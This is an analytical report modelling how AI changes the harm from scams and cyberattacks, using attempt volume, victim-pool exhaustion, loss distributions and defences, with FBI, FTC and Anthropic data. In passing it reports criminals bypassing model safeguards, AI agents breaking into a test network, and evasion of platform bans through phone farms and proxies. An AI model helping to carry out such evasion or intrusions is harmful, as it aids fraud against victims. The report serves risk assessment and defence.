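Anthropic's study of the 832 banned accounts is more worrying. About 67% used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. On average, the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

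These results conflict less than they seem, because they describe different people. Everyone in Anthropic's sample used AI and did enough with it to be noticed, while the forums also include people who tried it and gave up. The forums are therefore better evidence about whether AI has brought in many newcomers, and they suggest that it had not by mid-2026. They are poor evidence about closed criminal groups, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. The sample also ends months before AISI reported that AI models had broken into its Zero Energy network.

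In the hypothetical scam, the increase in harm is proportional to the share of operators who use AI. It is $50 million a year if 10% of them use it and $450 million a year if 90% do.

Anthropic's next report on misuse, from September 2026, covered scams as well as hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks in it as cheaper versions of known ones. If AI's main effect is to make known attacks cheaper, it should mostly increase the number of attempts each operator can make.

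### Attempts as working hours

When labour is what limits an operator, a simple model gives the number of attempts:

**attempts per operator = working hours per year ÷ hours per attempt**

In the invented scam, an operator works 2,000 hours a year. Finding and messaging one person takes 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours. Of every 100 people contacted, one replies, and the operator talks to that person for an average of 10 hours, which adds 0.1 hours per contact. Each contact therefore takes 0.2 hours in total, so the operator can make 10,000 contacts a year. The table shows what happens when AI takes over parts of the work.

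| What AI does | Outreach, hours per contact | Conversation, hours per contact | Contacts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| All the outreach | 0 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 90% of the conversation | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 18,000 |
| All the outreach and 90% of the conversation | 0 | 0.01 | 200,000 |

Either change alone at most doubles the number of contacts, because the other half of the work remains. Making both changes multiplies it by 20. The AI-assisted scam would reach the 30,000 contacts assumed at the start if AI did all the outreach and a third of the conversation.

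In this model, better messages can raise harm by less than a message test suggests, because replies take up the operator's time. Suppose AI writes an opening message that gets twice as many replies but saves no time. Conversation now takes 0.2 hours per contact, so the operator makes only about 6,700 contacts a year. If one in ten of the people who reply still loses money, the operator finds 13 victims a year instead of 10, an increase of about a third even though the success rate per contact has doubled.

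Small tasks that AI does not take over can also limit the number of contacts. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that persuading the victim to pay was too important to leave to AI. Suppose the operator does this personally and it takes 10 hours per victim. At a success rate of 0.1%, it adds an average of 0.01 hours per contact, which is less than 5% of the operator's year before automation. After automation, it takes as much time as the conversation work the operator still does, so the operator makes 100,000 contacts a year instead of 200,000.

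None of the insiders described a compound that had fully automated its conversations. Some compounds had automated parts of the first contact, but the insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. That may have changed since the interviews ended in 2025, as AI prices have been falling.

Working hours also vary. Hughes and colleagues describe forum users who combine fraud with low-paid manual work. Someone who spends 500 hours a year on scams would make a quarter of the contacts in the table, so applying the full-time figure to a forum's membership would greatly overestimate volume.

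For network intrusions, money rather than time can limit the number of attacks. AISI estimates that a human would spend 20 hours on The Last Ones. At that rate, an intruder could attack 100 networks a year. With an AI agent that needed only one hour of supervision per network, the same person could attack 2,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 2,000 attacks would cost $336,000, and an intruder with $20,000 could afford only 119.

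### What still limits an automated scam

A scammer who no longer needs much labour still needs ways to reach people and collect their money. Messaging and dating platforms ban accounts that behave like bots, so a scam operation has to keep replacing its accounts. Many services also ask for a phone number or proof of identity. Gressel and colleagues report that scam workers often set up profiles with bought identities, which cost $70 to $100 each.

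On the forums, experienced users advise beginners to start slowly, add random delays and test with spare accounts before risking their main ones. Hughes and colleagues saw much more discussion of phone farms and residential proxies in 2026. Phone farms are collections of real handsets under one operator's control, and residential proxies make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Criminals use both to get around platforms' limits on how many accounts one device can run.

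The number of attempts per operator is therefore the smallest of several limits:

**attempts per operator = smallest of (hours ÷ hours per attempt, budget ÷ cost per attempt, accounts × attempts per account)**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each account can contact 500 people before the platform closes it. An operator making 200,000 contacts a year then needs 400 accounts. At $85 per identity, these cost $34,000, which an operator who takes $1 million a year from 200 victims can easily afford. Supply may be the tighter limit. All 2,000 operators together would need 800,000 accounts a year, compared with 40,000 before automation. If sellers could provide only 200,000, each operator could make an average of 50,000 contacts, a quarter of what the working-hours model predicts.

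AI may loosen this limit too. The Poipet group used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, and Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers using AI tools to get past identity checks when opening fake accounts.

Criminals' ability to collect payments also limits harm. According to OHCHR, scam money typically passes through the bank accounts of money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts, before it becomes cryptocurrency and brokers launder it back into the banking system. At 50,000 contacts each and a success rate of 0.1%, the invented operators would find 100,000 victims a year. If a mule's account can take ten payments before the bank closes it, they would need 10,000 accounts, up from 2,000. A shortage of mules would leave some victims willing to pay but unable to get the money to the criminals, so in the harm formula it would lower the success rate rather than the number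 of contacts.

Criminals appear to have automated cashing out the least. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that handle it, although more established groups could be using such tools privately. The laundering community on Dread did not discuss AI until February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Faster operators and new ones

If the invented scam's 2,000 existing operators each triple their contacts from 10,000 to 30,000 a year, they make 60 million contacts in total. The total is the same if 4,000 new operators join and everyone makes 10,000. The harm may differ, because new operators are likely to be less skilled.

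Suppose 2,000 existing operators make 30,000 contacts each at the AI-assisted success rate of 0.2%, causing $600 million of harm, and AI also brings in 1,000 beginners. If each beginner makes 5,000 contacts and succeeds with 0.05% of them, together they find 2,500 victims and add $12.5 million. An assessor who only raised the number of operators from 2,000 to 3,000 would add $300 million instead. Beginners would eventually cause that much if they came to match the existing operators' contacts and success rate, so the estimate should include how long they have been operating. Whether higher profits attract beginners is part of how attackers respond to AI.

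Faster work can also reduce the number of operators. A compound with 300 workers that triples each worker's output could keep them all and make three times as many contacts, or keep 100 and make as many as before. In the second case, multiplying a UN headcount from before the change by the new output per worker would overstate the volume threefold.

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) tested whether cybercrime rose after generative AI became publicly available. According to Hughes and colleagues, it found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams. Data on total crime cannot show whether such a rise came from faster operators, new operators, or something unrelated to AI that happened in the same period.

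The distinction also matters for defence. Hughes and colleagues report that since late 2024 most tricks for bypassing mainstream models' safeguards have worked for a week or less. That may discourage a beginner, but it would do little to slow a compound whose workers mostly ask for translations and friendlier wording, which there is no obvious reason for safeguards to block.

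## The victim pool and how repeated attempts exhaust it

A scam can reach only a limited number of people, so the number of victims does not grow in proportion to the number of attempts. As operators send more messages, more of them go to people who have already lost money or who almost never fall for scams. In the invented scam, operators make 20 million contacts a year without AI and 60 million with it. If the victim pool is one million people, that is an average of 20 contacts per person without AI and 60 with it.

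### Counting people instead of contacts

Someone who falls for a contact with probability p resists it with probability 1 − p, and resists k contacts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For M people contacted k times each, the expected number of distinct victims is

**distinct victims = M × (1 − (1 − p)^k)**

The simple product M × k × p is close to the number of distinct victims when k × p is small. Here M is the number of people, k is the number of contacts each person receives, and p is the chance that a contact succeeds. If p is 1%, ten contacts per person catch 9.6% of people, and the product gives 10%. A hundred contacts catch 63%, but the product gives 100%. At 200 contacts, the product gives twice as many victims as there are people.

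The formula assumes that each person loses money at most once. It also assumes that contacts are independent, so someone who has resisted nine messages is as likely to fall for the tenth as for the first. In practice, a person who has seen through a scam will probably recognise the next copy of it, so later contacts would produce fewer victims than the formula predicts.

### When a few people are much more susceptible

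People also differ in how easily they are fooled. Suppose that 1% of the million people fall for 10% of contacts and the other 99% fall for 0.01%. The average success rate is then about 0.11%, close to the 0.1% in the invented scam. The table compares the number of victims in this population with the simple product and with the number in a population where everyone has the average rate.

| Contacts per person | Simple product | Everyone at the average rate | 1% highly susceptible |
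|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22,000 | 21,800 | 10,800 |
| 60 | 65,900 | 63,800 | 15,900 |
| 200 | 219,800 | 197,400 | 29,600 |

Going from 20 contacts per person to 200 multiplies the number of victims by 9 if everyone is equally susceptible, but by only 2.75 if susceptibility is concentrated in the 1%. In the concentrated case, about 8,800 of the 10,000 highly susceptible people have lost money after 20 contacts, so the number of new victims per round falls from about 1,100 in the first to about 220 in the twenty-first. By the two-hundredth round, nearly all new victims come from the majority, who rarely fall for an attack.

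This greatly reduces the effect of AI in the invented scam. When AI doubles both groups' success rates and triples the contacts, the number of victims rises from 10,800 to 21,800, so the uplift is about 2 instead of 6. At $5,000 per victim, the increase in harm is $55 million instead of $500 million. With a pool of 20 million people and the same mix, each person would receive one contact a year without AI and three with it, and the uplift would be about 5. An assessor therefore needs to know how many contacts each person receives from all the operators running that type of scam.

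Exhaustion also affects how to use a measured success rate. In this example, the rate would be about 0.11% in a test on people who have not seen the scam, but the average over 20 contacts is only 0.054%. A rate calculated from a year of real victims and contacts already includes the exhaustion at that year's volume, but it would be too high for a year with ten times as many contacts.

### How much people differ

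Companies that send their staff simulated phishing emails have some of the best data on repeated contacts. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 14,733 employees received up to eight such emails over 15 months. About 32% clicked at least once, and 31% of those clicked at least twice. If all employees had received eight emails and been equally likely to click, only about 16% of the clickers would have clicked again. Some employees seem more likely to click than others, although part of the gap may be due to employees receiving different numbers of emails.

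They differ much less than the people in the invented case. In that case, 29% of those who fell for one of eight contacts would fall for another, compared with 0.4% if everyone had the average rate. Real losses could still be very unequal, because many people who click on a link would never send a stranger money.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports similar results for more than 1,300 employees who received over 13,000 test emails in a year. About 35% fell for at least one, and roughly 30% of those employees fell for another. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attempts, so staff turnover can refill a victim pool that earlier attempts have partly exhausted.

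The company was also training its staff during the study, which makes the repeat rate harder to interpret. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that counts of repeat clicks reflect both lasting differences between people and real changes in their behaviour. A low repeat rate might mean that the first clicks were bad luck, or that people learned from them.

### Victims who pay again

The distinct-victims formula removes people from the pool after one loss, but many scams take money from the same person repeatedly. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, studied customer databases that US postal inspectors had seized from four mail scams, two offering fake prizes and two selling psychic readings. Between 1999 and 2018, the scams took 11.9 million payments from 1.4 million people, or nearly nine each. About 38% of victims paid once and provided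 3% of the revenue, while the 9% who paid more than 20 times provided 62%.

An assessor who counted each of these victims once, at the average loss per payment, would miss 88% of the harm. Suppose instead that victims leave the pool after an average of L losses, with each loss equally likely to be the last. The expected number of losses is then

**losses = M × L × (1 − (1 − p/L)^k)**

With L = 1, this is the distinct-victims formula, and as L grows it approaches the simple product. If L is 10 in the invented case, 20 contacts per person cause about 20,200 losses in total and 200 contacts per person cause about 106,400, or 5.3 times as many. A high L makes sense for a prize scam that takes about $24 at a time, but less so for a scam that empties a retirement account, because that victim may have little left to lose.

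Some people pay repeatedly because they are easier to persuade, and others because they receive more letters, since mail scammers trade "suckers lists" of people who have paid before. The seized databases cannot separate the two causes because, as the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) points out, they recorded payments but not unanswered letters.

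The same people can remain in the pool for years. Langton and colleagues also received 2,857 addresses from more recently intercepted payments, and about 70% of them already appeared in the seized databases. The scammers may have been writing mainly to names on their lists, so this overlap doesn't prove that few other people would have paid. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which repeated warnings by mail reduced the risk of paying again by only 22%.

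### Whom it pays to pursue

Many people who would fall for a scam never lose money to one, because finding them would cost the scammer more than they would pay. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, modelled this limit in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). The scams in the title promise a share of a large fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long conversation that takes up the scammer's time.

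In the model, a viable target is someone who will end up paying, and a false positive is someone the scammer pursues for nothing. Let G be the net gain from a viable target, C the cost of a false positive and d the density of viable targets, meaning their share of the population. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

**d > C ÷ (G + C)**

If 1% of people are viable, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from a viable person (G) is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt (C). When the gain is smaller, the scammer has to rank people by some visible sign and pursue only the likeliest. The scammer does best to stop when the next person's chance of being viable falls to C ÷ (G + C). Viable people ranked below that point are not attacked, because the scammer can't distinguish them well enough from everyone else.

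Herley gives an example in which the gain is nine times the cost, and the sign ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the scammer makes the most profit by pursuing 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, the most profitable share falls to 34%, because false positives are more common and the scammer must be choosier. Cutting the density by a factor of 10 therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

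The opening email can serve as the sign, because a story about Nigerian millions puts off most people who would back out later. The few who reply are therefore more likely to pay. The invented example below compares two emails sent to a million people, 100 of whom are viable and would pay $2,000 each.

| | Plausible email | Far-fetched email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 80 | 50 |
| Other people who reply | 5,000 | 500 |
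| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | $58,400 | $89,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $2 | $149,840 | $98,900 |

At $20 per conversation, the far-fetched email earns more even though it leads to fewer victims. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the plausible email becomes more profitable, and the number of victims rises from 50 to 80.

The same thing happens in Herley's example with a population of one million, 1% of them viable, if each victim pays $1,000 after a conversation that costs the scammer $100. If AI reduces that cost to $10, a conversation is worthwhile at a 1% chance of payment instead of 10%. The scammer then pursues about 188,000 people instead of 16,000 and finds 8,200 victims instead of 3,400, so nearly 12 times as many conversations produce only 2.4 times as many victims. Cutting the cost again, to $1, adds only about 1,700 more victims, because only 10,000 people are viable.

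Cheaper conversations also help scammers with little money. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a payment, a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 per conversation has about a 60% chance of running out of money before anyone pays. At $2 per conversation, the chance is below 1%. According to netwars' *The Sutton effect*, language models set up for scams are already available for as little as $30 a month.

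### Does the filtering argument hold up?

Herley's main evidence comes from a website that collects scam emails, where 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. This fits the filtering argument, but it would also fit if scammers copied one another's old emails. Measuring the effect would require sending two versions of an email and comparing how many of the people who reply to each go on to pay. Herley does not do this, and his figure for this scam of one viable person in 10,000 or 100,000 is a guess.

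A blog reply with the same title, flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, objects that the argument is circular. It also argues that scammers exploit particular biases, so even confident people with sensible advisers can fall for the scams. This is a fair objection to calling victims gullible, but the arithmetic still holds, because the model assumes only that some people are more likely to pay than others and that some visible sign identifies them. If the far-fetched story does not provide that sign, the explanation of the emails fails, but there is still a limit on who is profitable to pursue.

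Romance-baiting scams offer a partial test of the model. They open with a possible friendship or romance, which is far more believable than a secret fortune. The model predicts more believable openings when conversation costs scammers little, as it does in compounds that use trafficked workers. But these scams can also take far more from each victim, which by itself would make it worthwhile for scammers to pursue less promising people.

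### Several attackers, one victim

Attackers who target the same people reduce one another's takings. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, illustrate this with bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of them and the bank username for 1% of those. An attacker then gets into one account per million customers. If 100 attackers use the same method, they all get into the same account, and each can expect only a hundredth of the money.

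If 100 attackers would all take the same victims' money, multiplying one attacker's solo takings by 100 overestimates the total harm a hundredfold. The overlap is smaller when success depends partly on luck. If 20 operators each have an independent 10% chance of taking all of someone's money, multiplying 20 by 10% gives two full losses. The chance that at least one operator succeeds is 88%, so the victim's expected loss is 88% of the money. The distinct-victims formula gives this result, with operators in place of repeated contacts.

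AI may make such overlaps more common in network intrusions, because operators who use the same model are likely to find the same weaknesses. If the model can break into a particular network every time, a second operator who uses it there adds harm only by doing further damage, such as demanding another ransom. More attempts then add harm mainly by reaching new networks.

Making attacks easier might reduce their total harm, because attackers compete for the same pool of money. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to overfishing. Stolen money takes time to be replaced, while new criminals keep joining until the average one earns no more than in other work. Herley and Florêncio argue that once total phishing effort passes a certain level, making phishing easier attracts so much more of it that total takings fall.

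The prediction depends on how heavily criminals are already exploiting the pool. In the simplest model of this kind, total takings rise as costs fall, until an hour of phishing costs half of what it would earn from an untouched pool. Takings then drop as costs fall further. Herley and Florêncio do not estimate the size of the pool, so their model can't be used to tell which side of that peak a real scam is on. It is therefore not a basis for assuming that total harm will be limited as AI makes scams cheaper.

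### Does personalisation enlarge the pool?

A tailored message might deceive people who would otherwise be safe, or it might deceive the same susceptible people in fewer attempts. The difference becomes large at high volume. In the invented case with 200 contacts each, doubling the success rate among the highly susceptible 1% adds almost no victims, because almost all of them have already lost money. Doubling it among the other 99%, from 0.01% to 0.02%, adds about 19,000 victims.

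Existing message tests cannot show which of these happens. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked in a tailored email and 12% in an ordinary one. The tailored email may have persuaded many people who would never click in ordinary spam. But if everyone had a 12% chance of clicking in each ordinary email, six ordinary emails would also get 54% of people to click at least once. Each participant received only one email, so the results fit both explanations. A better test would send several ordinary emails first, then compare tailored and ordinary ones among the people who had not clicked.

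Only 10% of the victims in the mail-fraud databases paid for both a psychic reading and a fake prize. This suggests that the two offers appeal to partly different people, which is some reason to expect a larger pool. The evidence is limited because nobody knows how many victims received both kinds of letter.

In one example from Herley's model, a scammer can profitably pursue 34% of viable targets if they are all vulnerable to the same trick, but only about 2% if they are split evenly among 20 tricks, because each group is too small to be worth searching for. An AI system that could cheaply match each person to the right trick would remove the protection this variety provides and find up to 17 times as many victims.

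That would require good information about each person. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is viable. The attacker must find a sign that is 500 times as common among viable people as among others. Age is much too weak a sign. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) finds that victims in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely to be defrauded again than those in their 50s. A past payment is a far better sign. According to Langton and colleagues, US postal inspectors estimate that 3% of adults have mailed money to a mass-marketing scam and that 60–70% of those become victims again. But a list of past payers leads scammers back to people already in the pool. To enlarge the pool, AI would have to identify likely victims among people who have never paid, perhaps from the public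 information that the tool in the 2024 experiment collected.

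## Loss per victim

In the invented scam, every victim loses $5,000, but real losses from the same crime can range from a few dollars to a victim's life savings. The average loss also depends on which costs the assessor counts.

### What counts as a loss

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, divide the costs of cybercrime into four groups. Direct costs are the money that goes to the criminal. Response costs are expenses after the attack, such as consultants, new equipment and legal fees. Indirect costs include lost business, damaged reputations and harm to health. The fourth group is spending on defence, which is not part of the loss from any one attack. Their estimate leaves out indirect costs because measuring them takes more guesswork.

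The table applies these groups to two invented cases. In one, a company pays a ransomware gang and has to close for a week. In the other, a person puts money into a fake investment.

| Cost | Ransomware | Investment scam |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent to the criminal | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Response and recovery | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Lost profit or earnings | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $115,000 |

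Counting all these costs instead of only the payment multiplies the ransomware loss by five but raises the scam loss by just 15%. If the company had refused to pay and its other costs had stayed the same, it would still have lost $800,000, but an estimate based on ransoms would have counted the loss as zero. The $500,000 of lost profit may overstate the loss to society as a whole, though, because some of the company's customers will have bought from a competitor.

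Official ransomware figures are close to the narrow measure. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3,611 ransomware complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with $32.3 million in reported losses, or about $8,950 each. That total normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and some organisations report no amount. The average loss per complaint was about $21,100 in 2023 and $3,950 in 2024. Sixteen of the 2025 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of those reported a loss.

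Some crimes do most of their harm without taking much money. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. People under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of it in 2025, with an average loss of $115. An FBI programme that warns people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam notified 3,780 victims in 2025 and referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

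An assessor can put a price on distress, but that price is a value judgement. A price of $100,000 would nearly double the total for the investment scam in the table. Reporting the number of people affected separately keeps that judgement out of the dollar figure. The baseline and the AI-assisted estimate have to include the same costs.

### Why the formula needs the mean

Suppose the $5,000 average in the invented scam comes from unequal losses. Of every 100 victims, 90 lose $500, nine lose $10,000 and one loses $365,000. Together they lose $500,000, so the mean is $5,000, but the median, the loss of the victim in the middle, is $500. Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up most of the total. The median describes a typical victim's loss well, but only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of victims. Using the median would put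 the scam's baseline at $10 million a year instead of $100 million.

A small sample gives a poor estimate of this mean. In a sample of 20 victims, there is an 82% chance that nobody lost $365,000, in which case the average loss would be about $1,400. If one of them did, the average would be about $19,500. Even with 1,000 victims, the margin of error would be about ±45%.

Real losses can be even more uneven. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, received about a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses totaling $3.5 billion. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five of these reports involved no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700. About 200,000 people therefore lost money, and their mean loss was about $17,500, or 25 times the median.

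Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, a standard model of wealth. In this model, the share of all losses that falls on the worst-hit fraction P of victims is

**share = P^((α − 2) ÷ (α − 1))**

Here α is above 2, and the closer it is to 2, the more concentrated the losses are. For US household wealth, α is about 2.32, and the richest 1% hold a third of the total. In an older set of FBI complaints, with a mean loss of $5,580 and a median of $575, α was about 2.05. At that value, the worst-hit 1% of victims would account for nearly 80% of the losses.

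### One answer worth $10 billion

Surveys make the problem worse because they multiply each answer. If researchers survey 1,000 adults to represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who reports losing $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the loss is real.

In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, staff discarded the answers of two of the nearly 5,000 respondents, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. The survey estimated total losses at $15.6 billion. Including the two answers would have added $37.3 billion, for a total of about $53 billion, close to the FTC's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. The apparent drop in 2006 may therefore be due in large part to the exclusion of those two answers.

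Errors in survey answers about losses do not cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it without limit. When a crime is rare, each victim's answer also has a large effect on the average loss. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 finds about 20 of them, so each answer has a 5% weight in the average. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up a loss, half of the reported losses are invented.

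Researchers have several ways to limit these errors, but each can introduce a bias of its own:

- **Trimming.** Dropping the largest answers protects the estimate from false ones, but makes it too low if they are true. In the invented scam, dropping the top 1% would cut the mean from $5,000 to about $1,400. Counting every loss above $100,000 as exactly $100,000 would give $2,350.
- **Larger samples.** These reduce the effect of chance, but the share of people who exaggerate or refuse to answer stays the same. The cost can also be prohibitive. Florêncio and Herley calculate that measuring phishing losses as accurately as card fraud would take more than a million respondents.
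- **Extra sampling of large losses.** A US survey of household wealth chose 3,824 households at random and added 438 from the richest groups. Fraud researchers have no list of the people who lost most. They could use police complaints as a substitute, but would then miss large losses that nobody reported.
- **Verification.** Asking for bank records exposes exaggeration. But if interviewers check only the largest claims, they correct overstatements and leave understatements in place, which biases the result downward. Excluding people without records could also remove victims who paid in cash.

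Publishing the estimate with and without the largest answers would at least show how much it depends on them. Florêncio and Herley go further and recommend discarding any estimate reported without a median or other measure of concentration.

### Averages by type of crime

Complaints and bank records avoid the scaling problem, but their averages are easy to misread. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 859,532 complaints, $16.6 billion in losses and an average loss of $19,372. That average includes complaints from people who lost nothing. Only 256,256 complaints involved a loss, and the average among those was about $65,000. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) describes $19,372 as the average victim's loss.

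The FBI's 2025 average of $20,699 is also per complaint. If about 30% of complaints involved a loss, as in 2024, the mean loss among those complaints was about $69,000. If the success rate counts only attempts that end in a loss, the harm formula should use this higher figure. Using the lower one would understate the harm by a factor of more than three.

The table compares the FBI's averages with figures from two other sources. Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) gives median losses from 1,376 complaints by US scam victims, and the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, adds the median for romance scams. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) uses records from British banks and payment firms and covers scams in which victims make the transfer themselves.

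| Type of crime, 2025 | FBI, mean per complaint | Fraud.org, median | UK Finance, mean per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | – | – |
| Investment | $118,500 | $30,000 | £14,900 |
| Technical support | $44,700 | – | – |
| Romance | $40,100 | $15,000 | £6,200 |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | $8,900 | – | £671 |
| Phishing | $1,100 | $2,060 | – |

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. In the bottom row, the median for phishing is higher than the mean, probably because most people who report phishing to the FBI lost nothing. In 2024, for example, the FBI received 59,271 complaints about fake road-toll messages, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint.

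British averages are much lower, perhaps partly because UK Finance counts each bank account as a separate case, so a person who pays from two accounts appears twice, with a smaller loss each time. Its figures also come from banks, while the FBI's come from people who file complaints, and those with large losses may be more likely to file.

The Daily Hodl (2026) reports an FTC figure of $10,000 per person for investment scams and calls it an average, but it is more likely a median. If it were a mean, 790,000 people would have had to lose money to reach the $7.9 billion total. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 3 million reports that the FTC received about all types of fraud, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*.

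### Money that comes back

British victims got back 61% of the money they lost to these scams in 2025. The share was 78% for goods that never arrived and 48% for fake investments. Subtracting the returned money cuts the average loss from £671 to about £150 for undelivered goods, and from £14,900 to about £7,700 for fake investments.

UK Finance's repayment figures combine money recovered from the account that received it, which reduces the total harm, with refunds paid by the victim's bank, which only move the loss from the customer to the bank. An estimate of harm to society should subtract only the recovered money. A victim's own loss can be much smaller than the thief's gain. In the FTC's 2006 survey, victims of identity theft put the thief's gain at a median of $500 and their own loss at a median of zero.

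British banks and payment firms must now refund most victims, up to £85,000. According to the consumer group Which?, they repaid 89% of eligible losses between October 2024 and December 2025. The rule does not cover payments to overseas accounts or the part of a loss above the limit, so it protects victims least against the very large losses that dominate the mean.

An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, a success rate of 58%. That rate doesn't apply to fraud in general, because the frozen money equals only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. Stolen money is easier to recover when the response is fast, and cryptocurrency payments are particularly hard to reverse.

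Recovery scams, in which a criminal promises to retrieve a victim's earlier losses for a fee, can also lead to double counting. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, but it warns that this total may include money lost in the original scams.

### Whether AI changes the average loss

AI could increase the average loss by keeping up a convincing conversation for longer, or by producing fake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment. In the FBI's 2025 data, investment complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $145,100, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. But romance complaints that mentioned AI averaged $30,400, compared with $40,100 for all romance complaints.

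Neither gap measures AI's effect, because people who lost a lot of money may investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover that AI was involved. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI.

Some scams leave little room for larger losses. The FTC notes that when scammers persuade people to move money to "protect" it, the losses are often limited only by the victim's available funds. A more persuasive scammer could take more from someone who has already lost everything only by getting them to borrow. According to the FBI, investment scammers already offer victims loans to encourage larger deposits.

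AI could also lower the average loss, because cheaper conversations make it profitable to target people with less money. If the 100,000 victims it adds to the invented scam lost only $500 each and the others still lost $5,000, total harm would rise from $100 million to $150 million while the mean loss fell to $1,250. Someone who looked only at the mean might conclude that the scam was becoming less harmful.

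Investment complaints to the FBI changed in a similar way between 2024 and 2025. Their number rose by 52%, while the mean loss fell from about $137,100 to $118,500. Multiplying the 2024 mean by the 2025 count would have predicted $10 billion in losses, 16% more than the actual $8.6 billion. Dividing the increase in losses by the increase in complaints gives about $83,000 per additional complaint.

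The mean loss rose by 7% to about $207,900 among people aged 60 or over but fell by 26% to about $91,500 among everyone else. Nothing in the data links these changes to AI, and the overall mean could have fallen because more people with small losses, or none, filed complaints. In Britain, the number of investment scams also grew, by 26%, but the average loss rose by 11%. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributed the growth in US fraud losses partly to a sharp increase in reported losses of $100,000 or more.

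Since the average could move either way, an estimate should give the additional victims a loss figure of their own:

**harm with AI = existing victims × their average loss with AI + additional victims × their average loss**

With 100,000 additional victims, each $1,000 change in their estimated average loss changes the estimated yearly total by $100 million, as much as the entire baseline.

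## How attackers and defenders change the result

If AI doubles the hypothetical scam's success rate and nobody reacts, yearly harm rises from $100 million to $200 million. But higher profits will probably attract more operators, and banks will try harder to stop the scam as their customers lose more. New operators raise the total and better defences lower it, so multiplying fixed values for success rate, volume and victim losses can give an estimate that is too low or too high.

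### Which term a defence lowers

| Response | Term it mainly lowers |
|---|---|
| Spam filters, software patches, warnings before a payment | Success rate per attempt |
| Account bans, arrests, raids on scam compounds | Volume |
| Transfer limits, freezing stolen money, alerting victims in mid-scam | Loss per victim |
| Refunds from the victim's bank | None, because the loss moves to the bank |

Some defences fit in two rows. A bank that holds a suspicious payment prevents the whole loss if the victim has not yet paid anything, but only limits it if earlier payments have gone through. An assessor should count the effect only once. If payment holds prevent 20% of losses, lowering both the success rate and the average loss by 20% would wrongly cut the estimate by 36%.

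The FBI programme that warns people during cryptocurrency investment scams mainly lowers the loss per victim. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the programme has reached more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $60,000 per victim. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid. The saving is also small compared with the more than $11 billion that people reported losing in cryptocurrency-related crimes in 2025 alone.

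### A model with two reactions

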